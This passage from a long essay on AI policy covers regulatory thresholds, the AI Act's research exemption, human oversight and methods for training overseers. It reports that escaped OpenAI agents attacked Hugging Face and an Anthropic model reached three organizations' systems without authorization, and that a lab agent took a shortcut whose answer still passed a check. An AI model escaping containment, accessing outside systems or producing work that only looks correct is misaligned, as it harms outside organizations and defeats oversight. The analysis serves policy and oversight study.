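A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The gap between loss and capability is even larger over a longer period. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had barely advanced.

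Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never write the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. A limit on pretraining could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

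None of this shows that Pachocki has a reductive mental model of AI. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki's post acknowledges, including the neglect of progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. But the phrase "model IQ" leaves out these qualifications, and legislators are more likely to remember it than the qualifications.

The number could be useful despite its faults. One METR employee, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of closed models, but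 if it holds for them, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues support a cap because, though incomplete, it would slow progress, and developers could add other limits later.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what policymakers care about, but they are harder to measure precisely. For example, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models depended heavily on the choice of analysis. A company and its regulator could therefore disagree about whether a limit on such a measure had been reached.

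### The line between research and release

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. Lawmakers therefore had two situations in mind: a test that stays inside the laboratory and a trial that someone chose to run outside it.

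In two incidents in summer 2026, AI systems broke into outside organizations' systems while the companies developing them were still testing. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as a first test of the rules. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). It could open formal proceedings in December, but the decision may slip into January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases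 Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A company that has broken the rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. Those who think it doesn't argue that the incidents were tests, which Article 2 excludes. Those who think it does can cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But if a model in one of these incidents had never been on the market, its developer could reply that the duty had not yet begun.

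Policymakers who treat release as the start of the danger make a mistake similar to the medical students' discreteness bias. Before releasing a model, a company may use it internally for months, give it tools, and connect it to live systems. The model's ability to affect outsiders grows gradually and can be considerable by the time it is released.

The exemption still has a good rationale. Universities and small companies could hardly afford to treat every experiment as a product. Developers also need to run dangerous tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, so they can't put all the safeguards in place first. The exemption doesn't make it legal to hack a company, because Article 2 leaves other EU law in force.

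Lawmakers could keep the exemption but withdraw it when a system can reach people outside the laboratory. That rule would be almost as simple, but it might not have helped in July, because OpenAI had intended its environment to be sealed. An exemption that ended when a system actually reached an outsider would cover that case, whether or not the developer believed the environment was sealed.

### Borrowed analogies

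Policymakers often begin by comparing AI to something they already regulate. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023) collects 55 metaphors used in AI policy. Maas describes how they influence research, the political agenda, legislation and court decisions, and gives cases from internet law in which the choice of analogy affected the result.

Someone who compares AI to a medicine will probably want a regulator to approve each model before sale. But a medicine's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer can update a language model or give it new tools the following week. Someone who compares AI to nuclear technology may want inspections and treaties. Inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce and hard to process, but anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public.

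Both analogies are useful up to a point. The medicine comparison raises a good question about who should have to prove that a product is safe. Courts also have a principled reason to use analogies, because they should decide similar cases in similar ways. Maas warns only against using analogies without reflection, so policymakers don't have to give them up.

A court can also reject an analogy. Lin describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot gave a customer false information. A tribunal held the airline liable and dismissed the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible, as an employee might be. Some judges did less well after lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that an AI system had invented. They issued orders about "AI use" in general, although the problem was fabricated sources. Under such an order, a lawyer might have to disclose using an AI spell checker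 but would not have to disclose copying a false citation from a website.

Lin also applies the six misconceptions to publishers' AI policies. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible." The warning is accurate, but contrasting the two kinds of plausibility suggests that a system that predicts words can't also search the literature and check a claim. APS and the publisher SAGE both state that generative AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. An editor can't apply that claim to a manuscript, and would learn more by asking how reliably a particular system does a particular task.

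The American Psychological Association warns that whoever operates a generative AI system will probably have access to what people enter. This warning is sound for many chatbots, but a reviewer who runs a downloaded model on a personal computer need not send the manuscript to anyone. If a journal banned both uses to protect confidential manuscripts, it would be using a reductive model of AI, because accounting for this difference would change its decision.

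A rule can be sensible even when the reason given for it is poor. Lin approves of publishers' emphasis on disclosure, confidentiality and checking citations. An author who checks every citation because "AI is just autocomplete" does as much good as one with a better reason.

More accurately worded rules might also achieve little. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70 percent of journals had adopted AI policies, most of them requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing continued to rise, authors rarely disclosed it, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with and without policies. The most likely reason is that editors can't easily tell who used AI, a problem that a better mental model of how language models work wouldn't solve.

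### A person in the loop

Some rules depend on a simple picture of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop the system, for instance with a button. Lawmakers clearly knew that people defer to machines, because overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, but this awareness doesn't necessarily enable them to resist it.

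Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify faulty algorithms. He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and let the public review its case.

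Oversight is harder with AI agents, which choose their own steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call a human in the loop "a shallow picture of oversight." They observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it.

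Checking the steps takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know enough about a system, can see what it is doing and can control it. Most of the agents they have observed have ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but do much less to help users understand or observe the system. Someone who can't tell when to press a pause button gets little use from it, and may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. This evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a scientific setting, so it shows how such oversight fails but not how often.

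The word "oversight" can also hide the gap. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during use, from oversight, which detects failures, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid them. A bank that reviews its AI's loan decisions each month has oversight in this sense, but the review can't stop a bad decision today. They criticize the AI Act for asserting that human oversight is effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires, which leaves that difficult work to the bodies that write technical standards.

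Engineers who design the systems may oversimplify as much as policymakers do. In *Keeping it too simple*, Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues (2004) argued that building tools for complex work is itself complex work, so designers oversimplify it just as their users do. They may assume, for example, that a design principle will have the same effects in every workplace. The essay also assumes that designers will explain away contrary evidence with knowledge shields, but the researchers did not measure this. The essay was about engineers and earlier technology, so applying it to legislators and AI agents is an analogy.

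The analogy fits Article 14 fairly well. The article covers both a radiologist who can compare one AI-written report with the scan and an official who supervises an agent that has revised its plan several times in a few hours. A legislator who has the radiologist in mind will overestimate how much protection the official provides.

Article 14's defenders can point out that it requires much more than a person's presence, and that other parts of the Act make organizations give overseers suitable training and authority. Human review also does more than catch errors. A person refused a benefit can explain their circumstances to an official and ask for a reason, which is valuable even if the official misses many of the algorithm's mistakes. That is a good reason to have the official there, but not to approve a riskier algorithm on the assumption that the official will catch its mistakes.

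### Forecasts that were too slow

Rules take years to write, so policymakers have to guess what AI will be like when the rules take effect. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

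Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

These errors could come from a static bias like the medical students', but there are other explanations. A single surprise, such as faster progress in reinforcement learning, could make dozens of forecasts wrong together. Developers also work hard to improve on well-known tests, so scores may rise faster than the abilities they are meant to measure. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as on technology. Even a forecaster with a sound mental model could do badly over a period as short as eighteen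 months. The forecasters also weren't writing laws, so their record is only indirect evidence about people who write them.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the first draft. By then the 10²⁵ threshold was much less useful for identifying the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

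Lawmaking can be slow even when lawmakers expect AI to change quickly, because legislatures consult, debate and vote in stages to give people a say in the rules they live under. Lawmakers also gave the Commission the power to move the threshold, which they would hardly have needed if they thought AI would stay the same. They may still have underestimated how often the Commission would have to use that power.

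### Simple rules and simple beliefs

Legislators can fairly object to much of this. People have to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, and an inspector has to be able to check. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) gives the example of a law that can forbid either driving faster than 55 miles per hour or driving at an excessive speed. The fixed limit is easier to obey and enforce, and legislators can choose it knowing that it will be too high for an icy road and too low for an empty one.

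The objection is right that a crude rule is poor evidence of a crude understanding. It applies well to compute thresholds, whose supporters openly describe them as a filter, and to Pachocki's proposal. Policymakers' beliefs are easier to judge from the reasons they give, whether they provide for exceptions, and what they do when a case doesn't fit. By this standard, the publishers' statements about human creativity are stronger evidence of a crude understanding, because the publishers offer them as reasons and inspectors don't need them to enforce a rule. The research exemption is harder to judge, and the Commission's handling of the summer incidents should be better evidence than the text.

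People who had no part in writing a rule also rely on it. A legislator may know exactly what a threshold leaves out, but a hospital manager who reads that a model falls below it may conclude that the model is safe. The simplification then harms the manager's decision, however well the legislator understood it. A driver can see when ice makes the speed limit unsafe, but the manager has no comparable way to notice that a small model is unusually capable.

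Regulators could look for such cases themselves. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, including ordinary-looking ones, partly to learn what their usual filters miss. The Commission could likewise test a few randomly chosen models below the compute threshold each year. If none were dangerous, it would have some evidence that the threshold works. If the tests did find a dangerous model, the Commission already has the power to designate it.

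## Teaching methods that correct oversimplified understanding

Researchers and trainers have tried several ways of teaching medical students, schoolchildren, managers and US Marines to correct oversimplified beliefs. Teaching is needed because a legislature can amend a rule without changing the belief behind it. Some of these methods are supported by dozens of controlled experiments, others by little more than a description. Using any of them to train people who oversee AI is an extrapolation.

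### Cognitive flexibility theory

The researchers who named the reductive bias also proposed a remedy, cognitive flexibility theory. It is meant for "ill-structured" subjects, in which most cases involve several interacting ideas and the combination varies even between cases with the same name. Even a subject that is orderly in the classroom can be ill-structured in use. The rules of mechanics are fairly regular, but an engineer building a bridge has to adapt them to a particular river and budget.

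In such a subject, a student who has learned one ready-made explanation for each kind of case will often apply the wrong one. Under the theory, students should instead learn many smaller pieces of knowledge and practice combining them. Spiro and colleagues compare this to getting to know a landscape by crossing it in many directions.

They built a computer program about the film *Citizen Kane* to demonstrate the idea. The program divides the film into short scenes and labels each with its themes. A student who has to explain why Kane never achieves his ambitions can call up the scenes that combine ambition, principles and the corrupting effect of wealth. In one scene, Kane decides to promise his newspaper's readers honesty, and his associate Bernstein warns him not to make promises he can't keep. In another, at a lavish party, Bernstein presses Kane to promise to buy statues in Europe. Kane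 promises, but adds that Bernstein can't expect him to keep his word. Someone watching the film in order could easily miss the connection, which is much clearer when the scenes appear together.

### What the theory asks of teachers

The 1991 report by Feltovich and colleagues lists teaching principles based on the theory. Teachers should first find out what students already believe, then challenge those beliefs directly. A vague challenge may not address the mistaken belief. For example, many physics students think a moving object must have a force constantly pushing it, and everyday life seldom contradicts them because friction soon stops anything that nobody pushes. A puck gliding across ice would challenge this belief more directly than another problem about pushing a cart.

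Several other principles address mistakes the researchers had seen in medical students. The students tended to keep connected ideas apart, so the report recommends teaching concepts in clusters. For instance, a lesson on what opposes blood flow should also cover how heart muscle activates and how the body uses energy. Because students stretch a single analogy too far, teachers should represent a difficult concept in more than one way. They should also teach concepts through many varied cases, including some that look alike but depend on different ideas, and have students work with the cases instead of just reading about them.

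These methods take a lot of time. Feltovich and colleagues doubt that a school could teach a whole curriculum this way, and would reserve the methods for a few concepts that are both important and hard. They also want exams to change, because students who expect to be tested on recall will memorize.

### Several analogies for one muscle

Using a set of analogies is the most fully developed method for teaching a concept in more than one way. Medical students often picture a muscle fiber as a rowing crew, with the oars standing for the small arms on the myosin that pull on the actin. According to Spiro and colleagues, telling students where an analogy is wrong doesn't help much, because over time they remember the analogy and forget the warning. The Army report therefore adds more analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in an earlier one.

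| Analogy | What it gets right | What is still wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms pull, let go and pull again. | The oars move in unison, and would tangle if the boat were too short. |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull is toward the middle. | Oars slip through water, while the arms grip the actin. |
| A turnbuckle | Attached parts move toward the middle without changing length, and can go only so far. | There are no separate arms, and little to suggest how far a fiber can stretch. |
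| Finger cuffs | The fiber's covering gets narrower as it lengthens, then stops it from stretching further. | Nothing inside the covering produces force. |
| A galley with someone choosing who rows | Only some of the arms pull at any one time. | The rowers' source of energy is missing. |

A turnbuckle is a metal frame with a threaded rod screwed into each end. Turning the frame draws both rods inward, but neither the frame nor the rods get shorter. This corrects the idea that the arms pull on something as loose as water. It also shows the limit to shortening better than tangled oars do, since the rods can move inward only so far.

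Finger cuffs are a woven toy tube with room for a finger in each end. Pulling the fingers apart makes the tube longer and narrower until it grips them and can't stretch any further. The tissue around muscle fibers works similarly. This analogy addresses the students' mistake about heart failure by suggesting why the fibers of an enlarged heart don't stretch so far that they lose their grip.

A student who knew only these three analogies would still not know about activation, the main factor in the researchers' own explanation of heart failure. The galley analogy introduces activation, since someone decides how many rowers to use. For the failing heart as a whole, the researchers suggest replacing the familiar analogy of a saggy balloon with a dying car battery.

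Keeping track of all these pictures is hard, so Spiro and colleagues suggest combining them in one image, such as rowers drawn over a finger cuff, and making only the relevant parts stand out. A student would think mainly of the turnbuckle when a fiber is short and of the finger cuffs when it is long. The idea is sensible, but neither experiment below tested it.

### Experiments with rearranged cases

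The Army report describes an experiment in which high school students read about twentieth-century developments such as Freud's theory of the unconscious, the uncertainty principle in physics and mass production. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions. The conventional version grouped the cases into chapters by theme, and students read it three times. The criss-crossing version had no chapters. Its commentary linked the cases in pairs, and the pairs were different each time.

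Scores on a test of what the text had said rose 83.4 percent from the pretest in the conventional group and 41.9 percent in the criss-crossing group. But scores on a test of transfer, which means using knowledge in a new situation, rose 28 percent in the conventional group and 129 percent in the criss-crossing group.

The contrast is striking, but the percentages may overstate the method's benefit, because percentage gains look large when starting scores are low. For example, a student who goes from 2 points to 4.6 has improved by 130 percent. The Army report gives neither the starting scores nor the number of students. On the transfer test, students had to recall the gist of unfamiliar quotations about the century, which is still a memory task and very different from making a decision. In similar experiments by the group, the same method produced better results on each kind of test, but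 the differences were often small.

Jacobson and Spiro (1993), in *Hypertext learning environments, cognitive flexibility, and the transfer of complex knowledge*, used a more demanding test. They randomly assigned 34 people to one of two computer-based ways of studying the social impact of technology. Both groups began with similar reading. One then explored the cases from several perspectives, while the other drilled on multiple-choice questions. Instruction took about four hours over two weeks. Participants took short-answer tests on the material and wrote essays analyzing situations they hadn't studied.

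| Average score | Criss-crossing | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer test of facts | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Essay after session 2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Essay after session 4 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

The drill group knew more facts, but the criss-crossing group wrote better essays by the end. After the second session, the criss-crossing group's lead was still small enough to be due to chance. A manager who tested trainees halfway through such a course would have seen that they had learned fewer facts and shown no clear benefit, and might well have canceled the course.

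This is better evidence than the first experiment, though 34 people is a small sample. Both groups had several representations of the material during the initial reading, so the difference in their essays can't be due to the theory's principle of using several representations. Multiple-choice drill is also poor preparation for writing an essay, so a group that spent the same time discussing practice problems with a teacher would have been a tougher comparison.

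Spiro and colleagues had expected the benefit to come late, because learners need enough connected knowledge before they can combine it well. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any short experiment that found no benefit. A full-length course would be a fairer test. They call their results only suggestive.

### Failing in a simulation

Both of these experiments taught people something new. People who are already confident in a flawed mental model may first need to unlearn it, which means losing enough confidence in it for a better one to replace it. Klein and Baxter argue that people otherwise use the old model to dismiss the lesson. They think learners often need a baffling event or an unmistakable anomaly before they begin to doubt their model.

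One method for correcting oversimplified understanding is a two-day program for managers by the psychologist Lia DiBello and her colleagues. On the first day, the managers ran a simulation of their own business that was designed to make them fail in the same ways they were failing at work. On the second day, they tried again, with a chance to develop and use a different way of thinking about the business.

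John Schmitt's Tactical Decision Games for the Marine Corps are much cheaper. These pencil-and-paper exercises put Marines in difficult situations and challenge their ideas about tactics or leadership. A Marine who makes a bad decision can reconsider it without anyone getting hurt.

Both designs may work better than simply telling people they are wrong. The zipper experiments suggest that people can lose confidence in their understanding without learning which belief to doubt. DiBello's managers failed in a way they could recognize from their own work, which should make the mistake easier to identify, and they had a second day to replace the beliefs they had given up.

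But Klein and Baxter offer these programs as examples of unlearning and report no results from either. They say they know of no explicit research on unlearning by individuals, as opposed to organizations. To test whether the planned failure matters, a researcher could give one group of managers DiBello's program and another group two days of ordinary practice in the same simulation, then compare their later decisions at work. The second group might improve just as much, because two days of practice is useful even without the planned failure.

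### Texts that name the mistake

Refutation texts require the fewest resources of these methods and have the strongest evidence. They state a common misconception, identify it as wrong and then explain the correct idea, while ordinary texts give only the correct idea. The medical students' main textbook was an ordinary text because it never mentioned overstretching.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies, with 10,265 people in total, that compared a refutation text with another text on the same scientific subject. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64 percent of those who read the other text. The benefit is modest, but a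 refutation takes only a few extra sentences.

The benefit varied considerably between studies. For accurate beliefs, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.33, nearly as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, refutation texts would do the same as or worse than ordinary ones in roughly one setting in eight. Danielson and colleagues examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none reliably changed the result. A teacher therefore has no good way to know whether a particular text will work without trying it.

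These texts may also be better at correcting single claims than whole ways of thinking. Danielson and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility but understands viruses no better. They say most researchers recommend longer and more interactive teaching for deeply embedded concepts. The heart failure misconception is somewhere in between. A text could refute the single claim it includes, but several other beliefs support that claim, and a student who kept them could easily reason their way back to it.

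*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of messages that correct misinformation, combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect, but some of the misinformation's influence remained. Corrections also worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. Teachers who follow the advice to find out what students believe may therefore make a mistaken belief harder to correct if they ask students to argue for it. Asking students to predict what will happen in a particular case is probably safer, because it also exposes the belief but doesn't require them to defend it.

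### Comparing decisions with experts

ShadowBox, a method Klein helped develop, lets trainees compare their thinking with that of experts who don't have to be present. A trainee works through a realistic scenario that stops at several points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as what to do next or which information to look for, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why.

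The experts' reasons are probably the most useful part, because a learner can choose the same option as the experts without noticing the detail that makes it right. Reading the reasons could show the learner what they missed, which comparing only the rankings would not.

Klein and Joseph Borders tested the method on American soldiers and Marines in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016). After half a day of training, their rankings were closer to the experts'. This is a reasonable first test, but it uses the same kind of task as the training, so a trainee could improve by learning what this panel tends to prefer without becoming better at handling real situations.

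The method also depends on the experts being right. A few years ago, a ShadowBox exercise written by a panel of interpretability researchers would probably have taught trainees to avoid studying individual neurons, advice that now looks doubtful. Trainees' scores would have improved even if the panel was wrong. A panel that disagreed about some of the options would make scoring harder but give trainees a more accurate picture of an unsettled subject.

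### When simple material should come first

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, is a good reason to doubt much of this advice. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. An expert can treat a familiar combination of ideas as a single thing, but a beginner has to keep track of every part and how the parts affect one another. Four unfamiliar ideas make six pairs, and a beginner who meets them all in a realistic case may be too busy following it to learn anything.

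In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argue that beginners should have strong guidance, such as worked examples that show each step of a solution. Cognitive flexibility theory also calls for guidance. The *Citizen Kane* program, for example, came with expert commentary. The argument therefore counts against the theory less than it might seem to. The two sides disagree more about whether to simplify the material.

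Feltovich and colleagues say that teaching a simple version of an idea first often backfires, because students become satisfied with it and resist the fuller one. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews with students who had already been taught simplified lessons, so it can't show that those students would have done better without such lessons.

*Assimilating Complex Information* (2002), by Pollock, Chandler and Sweller, is a more direct test, and its results support starting with a simplified version. Industrial trainees learned to carry out electrical safety tests. Some beginners first learned the steps separately, without the explanation of how they fit together, and then studied the full version. They understood the material better than beginners who studied the full version twice. Trainees who already knew more about the subject gained nothing from the simpler start.

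These findings are compatible if different simplifications have different effects. The beginners learned an incomplete account of the electrical tests, but nothing in it was false, so they could add to it later without giving anything up. Medical students who learn about the heart from the force curve for skeletal muscle get a partly wrong account. They have to abandon the wrong part later, and many don't. A teacher can leave out a great deal in a first lesson, but should be wary of a simplification that a later lesson will contradict.

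Using smaller cases also reduces the load. Spiro and colleagues recommend starting with "mini-cases," such as one short scene from a film or part of a battle, in which several ideas still interact. Students can understand a mini-case in a few minutes and see from the start that the ideas are connected.

The best method also depends on the learner's goal and knowledge. Spiro and colleagues wrote in 1988 that the extra mental load is pointless if the subject is simple or if students need only an introduction. In both experiments with rearranged cases, the more conventional method was better for learning facts. A new employee who needs to know what a system prompt is should probably get a definition and a clear example, but will need varied and untidy cases before judging whether a system is safe to release.

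Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that the detailed help that benefits beginners can hold back more advanced learners, a pattern they call the expertise reversal effect. Klein and Baxter cite a 1997 study by Schmidt and Wulf in which constant feedback improved people's performance during practice but interfered when they had to use the skill afterward. Klein and Baxter suspect that people who get rapid feedback from an instructor don't learn to look for their own. Auditors usually work without an instructor who knows the right answer, so their training should at some point have them practice without one.

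## Training overseers to predict AI behavior

Several research groups have tried to teach people where a particular AI system will fail. Their participants were mostly students and people recruited online, not professional auditors, red-teamers or officials.

### Lessons about a model's weak spots

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people when to rely on an AI system and when to ignore it. In an earlier experiment, they had shown participants examples of an AI's mistakes and asked them to describe where it went wrong. Only half did so accurately, so the researchers built a program to write the descriptions.

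The program starts with records of how people do a task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar cases, and searches for clusters in which people would make fewer mistakes by relying on the AI either more or less. A language model then describes each cluster, and the program looks for counterexamples and prompts the model to improve the description. For one cluster of road images, the language model first described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After a counterexample of a busy city street, it added that the highway was uncongested.

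In each lesson, a trainee judged one case with the AI's answer on screen and learned who was right. The trainee then read the description of the cluster and advice on whether to trust the AI there. The researchers tried this on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred images with help from an image-recognition model, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

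| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and advice on each case, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Another group practiced with feedback on clusters found by a different method, without seeing any descriptions, and scored 80.4 percent. The difference between that group and the fully taught group could be due to chance, so much of the benefit may have come from practice.

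The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5-turbo was far better than the participants at these questions, and its written explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already gave people a reason to be careful. Even the participants who had no lessons had read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of question.

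### Which failures are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigates why the lessons had failed with a language model. It divides this kind of training into four stages. First, a researcher chooses a model and a set of questions, and separates out the questions the model gets wrong. A program then describes the model's failure patterns, which are groups of tasks it gets wrong unusually often. Next, people learn these patterns. Finally, the researcher measures whether the teaching worked. A problem at any stage could make the whole method look useless.

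Two numbers help decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's wrong answers that fall within the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In an invented example, a model answers 200 math questions and gets 50 wrong. The groups in the example can overlap.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
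|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 40 | 80 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| Unit conversions | 20 | 20 | 20/50 = 40% | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 4/50 = 8% | 4/1 = 4.0 |

Someone who stopped using the model for word problems would avoid most of its errors but lose 80 right answers. A warning about Roman numerals would nearly always be correct but would not explain 46 of the errors. Unit conversions are probably the best single topic to teach, though a hospital might accept a lower error ratio than a student would.

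Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school math problems into groups by the skill each one required. They counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least one question in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, with 11.2 percent. (They left out one skill on which accuracy was zero.) Claude 3 Opus had four, while the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku had seven each.

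Teachable patterns therefore existed, and the lessons didn't fail for lack of them. But a person who learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still be unable to predict nearly nine-tenths of its errors. There is only slight evidence, from five models made by two companies, that better models generally have fewer patterns. If this holds, this kind of training will become less useful as models improve.

The researchers next tested whether automated methods could rediscover patterns that the researchers already knew about. A language model scored how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. This method's average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.47, depending on the model and the questions. The clustering method from the 2023 study never averaged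 more than 3.25.

A description that scores 4 is usually good enough to teach, but one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. One program's description of a pattern about multiplying and dividing fractions emphasized adding and subtracting them, so a trainee who learned it would be suspicious of the wrong problems.

Poor descriptions could explain why the 2023 lessons failed, as Stringham and colleagues suggest. But their own experiment with people reused those descriptions and had a positive result, so the descriptions can't have been useless. The test of the programs also covered only known patterns, whereas overseers most need to find ones nobody has noticed.

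### Better predictions after teaching

Stringham and colleagues first piloted that experiment with six people recruited online, but only two seemed to understand the task. They then recruited 20 people from their own network, mainly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

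Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and the others gained 11.

Stringham and colleagues did not measure how accurately people answered the questions with the AI's help. The finding that lessons left this accuracy unchanged comes from the 2023 experiment, which had different participants. Both results could easily be true, because someone may know that the AI will probably get a question wrong and still have no better answer, especially on questions that people alone got right only about half the time. Auditors often need to predict failures, so the newer study's measure suits oversight better.

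The evidence for the improvement is limited because the study had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without any teaching, and the scoring may have inflated the gain. Some questions matched none of the patterns that participants learned, and the correct answer to these was apparently "uncertain." No participant gave that answer before the teaching, but participants gave it 63 percent of the time afterward. If five of the 20 questions were of this kind, as the study's description suggests, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points (5/20 × 63), which is most or all of the average gain. Participants may have learned when to say "uncertain" more than they learned where the model fails.

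Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's performance rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics and from 13 to 87 percent for global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent for machine learning. Participants had learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have assumed that this included moral questions. The lesson may have been true, but they applied it too widely, much as medical students did with the sliding filament theory.

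### Rules with examples and practice

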